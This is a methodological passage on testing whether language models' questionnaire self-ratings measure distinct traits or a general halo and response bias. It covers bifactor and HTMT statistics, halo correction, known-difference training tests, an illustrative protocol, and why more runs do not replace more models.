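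Adding observers improved agreement with the assigned profiles until there were about five to seven, or 25 to 35 conversations per character at five conversations per observer. The same model played every observer, so averaging their ratings could not remove an impression they all shared. Halo is easier to separate in human ratings, where each rater can have a different one. *Social desirability in personality inventories: The nature of the evaluative factor* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2014) reports one evaluative factor in people's self-ratings and another in ratings by their peers, and the two were uncorrelated.

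### Measuring how distinct the scales are

Before collecting answers, the researcher decides which end of each scale is desirable. The researcher then scores every scale so that a high score is desirable and calculates the correlations between scales. A general impression should make nearly all of these correlations positive and similar in size. Three other statistics help show how far the scales have merged.

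A bifactor model gives each item $j$ a loading $\lambda_j$ on a general factor and a loading $\gamma_j$ on a factor for its own trait, and treats all the factors as independent. The general factor's share of the common variance (ECV) is

$$\text{ECV} = \frac{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2 + \sum_j \gamma_j^2}.$$

The same loadings give omega hierarchical, the general factor's share of the variance in the total score.

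The heterotrait-monotrait ratio needs no factor analysis. It divides the average correlation between items of two different scales, $A$ and $B$, by the typical correlation between items within each scale:

$$\text{HTMT}_{AB} = \frac{\bar r_{AB}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{AA}\,\bar r_{BB}}}.$$

Two invented questionnaires, each with six scales of four items, show how these statistics behave. In the first, every item loads 0.4 on the general factor and 0.5 on its own trait. In the second, the loadings are 0.6 and 0.2.

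| Statistic | First questionnaire | Second questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach's alpha of each scale | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between any two scales | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| Heterotrait-monotrait ratio | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| General factor's share of common variance | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Omega hierarchical | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Share of a scale score specific to its trait | 45% | 7% |

Alpha is almost the same in both questionnaires, although a patience score from the second would contain hardly any separate information about patience. Omega hierarchical is high in both because it concerns the total of all 24 items, in which the six traits partly average out, so it can miss a change that the other statistics detect. In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's survey, omega hierarchical was already close to 1 in people's answers to three of the four questionnaires. It was no higher in the models' answers to those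 three, even though the general factor accounted for a larger share of the common variance.

Response bias affects all these statistics, so the researcher should first remove it with balanced items. Fitting a bifactor model to 24 items requires data from far more than 25 language models. With only 25, it is safer to use the correlations between the six scale scores.

#### Predicting another score from all the traits

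Correlations with an outside questionnaire can also give a false sense of success. *Beyond Persona Prompting* gave simulated people questionnaires on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination, then compared how each score correlated with the Big Five in the simulation and in published studies of people. The two patterns matched at 0.87 on average. But a crude halo pattern, in which every desirable trait correlates equally with every desirable outcome, matched the published results at 0.82 without using any of the model's answers.

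The researchers then predicted each score from all five traits at once, which estimates what each trait adds when the others stay constant. If the scores reflected only a halo, no trait should predict them clearly better than the rest. In all ten trained versions of the simulator, conscientiousness was the strongest predictor of grit and extraversion was the strongest predictor of leadership, as research on people suggests. The expected trait was the strongest predictor of self-esteem in only five versions and of procrastination in only six.

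This test reduces the influence of halo but may not remove it, because scores on five traits measure the general impression imperfectly. Openness still had a coefficient of 0.16 for grit in the simulation, compared with 0.02 in people.

### The dispute over subtracting halo

Statistically removing a general factor that contaminates the scores can also remove real information. In 1980, Frank Landy and colleagues proposed this correction for ratings of workers. A supervisor would rate each worker's overall performance as well as specific qualities, and the researcher would keep only the part of each specific rating that the overall rating could not predict. Critics including Kevin Murphy and Charles Hulin objected that a good worker's overall rating is high partly because the worker really is good at many things, so subtracting it removes true halo along with illusory halo.

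Removing the overall rating can also leave the same correlations whether the original ones came from real connections between traits, a general impression, or both. Suppose six traits have equal variances and equal correlations with one another, and the overall rating is their average. After that average is removed, the six scores always add up to zero, so they correlate at −0.2 in all three cases.

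In Vaugrante and colleagues' experiment, harmful training made the GPT-4.1 models rate themselves much worse on all six pairs. Subtracting each group's average from its ratings would hide this warning from a safety team, because every remaining value would be within 0.09 of zero both before and after the training.

It is better to keep both the general and specific scores and compare each with behaviour. The general score contains true halo if it predicts overall harmfulness. A specific score adds information if it is better than the general score at predicting the behaviour it covers.

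### A known-difference test

A more direct test is to change one disposition and see which answers change with it. A researcher could train a model to object more often when users are wrong, measuring its directness, caution, formality and other habits before and after training. The trained model would then complete the questionnaire in a fresh context.

Suppose directness in the behavioural tests rises by 1.0 standard deviation, and the other behaviours improve by 0.1 on average. If the self-rating of directness rises by 0.8 and the other self-ratings rise by about 0.1, the questionnaire has detected a specific change. If the other self-ratings rise by 0.6, most of that rise is illusory halo. If the model agrees more both with statements that it is direct and with statements that it is indirect, response bias is the more likely cause.

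Measuring all the behaviours is essential, because training can have broad side effects, and a broad change in self-ratings would then be accurate. Changing something with little moral significance, such as the length of replies, is also worthwhile, because a general impression should then stay roughly the same.

Instructions take less effort than training and work with models that outsiders can't retrain, but the model may just repeat them, as Huang and Hadfi's characters did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's experiment on simulated employees offers a useful design. They changed one fact in each profile, such as job role or gender, kept everything else the same, and measured the change on 12 scales. Changing gender moved the answers by only 0.06 human standard deviations on average, far less than changing the role did. They recommend reporting changes in human standard deviations instead of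 as $d_z$, which can make a tiny but uniform shift look large.

A good way to check the questionnaire is to tell the model to present itself in the best possible light. The model should then agree more with the favourable statements at both ends of a trait. If it doesn't, the questionnaire probably can't detect a general impression.

### A worked protocol

The following protocol is an illustration, not a design that anyone has tested. It covers six traits: directness, caution, formality, amount of detail, initiative and willingness to express uncertainty. Each has four statements like those in the directness example. The total number of answers per model is

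$$6 \text{ traits} \times 4 \text{ items} \times 2 \text{ scale directions} \times 2 \text{ presentation modes} \times 20 \text{ runs} = 1{,}920.$$

Half of the answers come from prompts that each contain one item, which takes 960 calls. The other half come from prompts that contain all 24 items in random order. These prompts use two versions of the questionnaire, each with the scale reversed on a different half of the items, and 20 runs of each version take 40 calls. The study therefore needs 1,000 calls per model.

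The researcher converts all answers to degrees of agreement, then calculates four scores for each trait. The trait score and the evaluation score come from Peabody's two comparisons. The average answer minus the midpoint measures a tendency to agree, and half the difference between the two scale directions measures a preference for high numbers. Before collecting any data, the researcher writes down how to interpret the results.

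| Explanation | Results that would support it | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | Evaluation scores for different traits correlate positively across models | Evaluation scores are unrelated across traits and average about zero |
| Response bias | Models differ widely in their tendency to agree or their preference for high numbers | Both tendencies are close to zero in every model |
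| Distinct traits | A trait score correlates more with the same trait in the other presentation mode than with other traits, and training one behaviour changes mainly its own score | Trait scores depend on the presentation mode, or training one behaviour changes them all |

More than one explanation may be correct. If the evaluation scores correlate only when the items appear together, earlier answers in a reply are probably influencing later ones. If nearly all the evaluation scores are above zero but do not correlate, the models probably share a favourable self-description. In either case, tests of behaviour are needed to show whether the favourable answers are accurate.

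### Why more runs do not replace more models

With 20 runs, random variation in a model's answers matters little. If a single run's score had a reliability of 0.60, the average of 20 runs would have a reliability of 0.97, and the average of 80 runs 0.99. But a correlation across models also depends on which models are in the study, and extra runs don't change that.

To calculate a 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ independent models, the researcher first transforms it and finds the limits

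$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}},$$

then converts the limits back to correlations. With 25 models and a correlation of 0.30 between two traits, $z$ is 0.31 and the limits are −0.11 and 0.73. These correspond to correlations of −0.11 and 0.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight negative relationship to a strong positive one. The number of runs does not appear in the formula.

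A researcher who counted 25 models with 20 runs each as 500 cases would get an interval of 0.22 to 0.38 and wrongly conclude that the correlation was well established. Counting each model as one case gives −0.11 to 0.62, and the correct interval may be even wider because models from the same family are not independent. If the 25 models carried only as much information as 15 independent ones, the interval would be −0.25 to 0.70. To check for this problem, Contreras repeated the factor analysis with one family left out each time and found that the Verbosity factor depended most on a single family, OpenAI's.

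A study needs at least 44 independent models for the interval around a correlation of 0.30 to exclude zero. A team with only a few models can still learn from experiments within each model, such as comparing joint with separate presentation, or comparing self-ratings before and after training. More runs of these experiments make the estimate for each model more precise, but they don't show whether other models would respond the same way.
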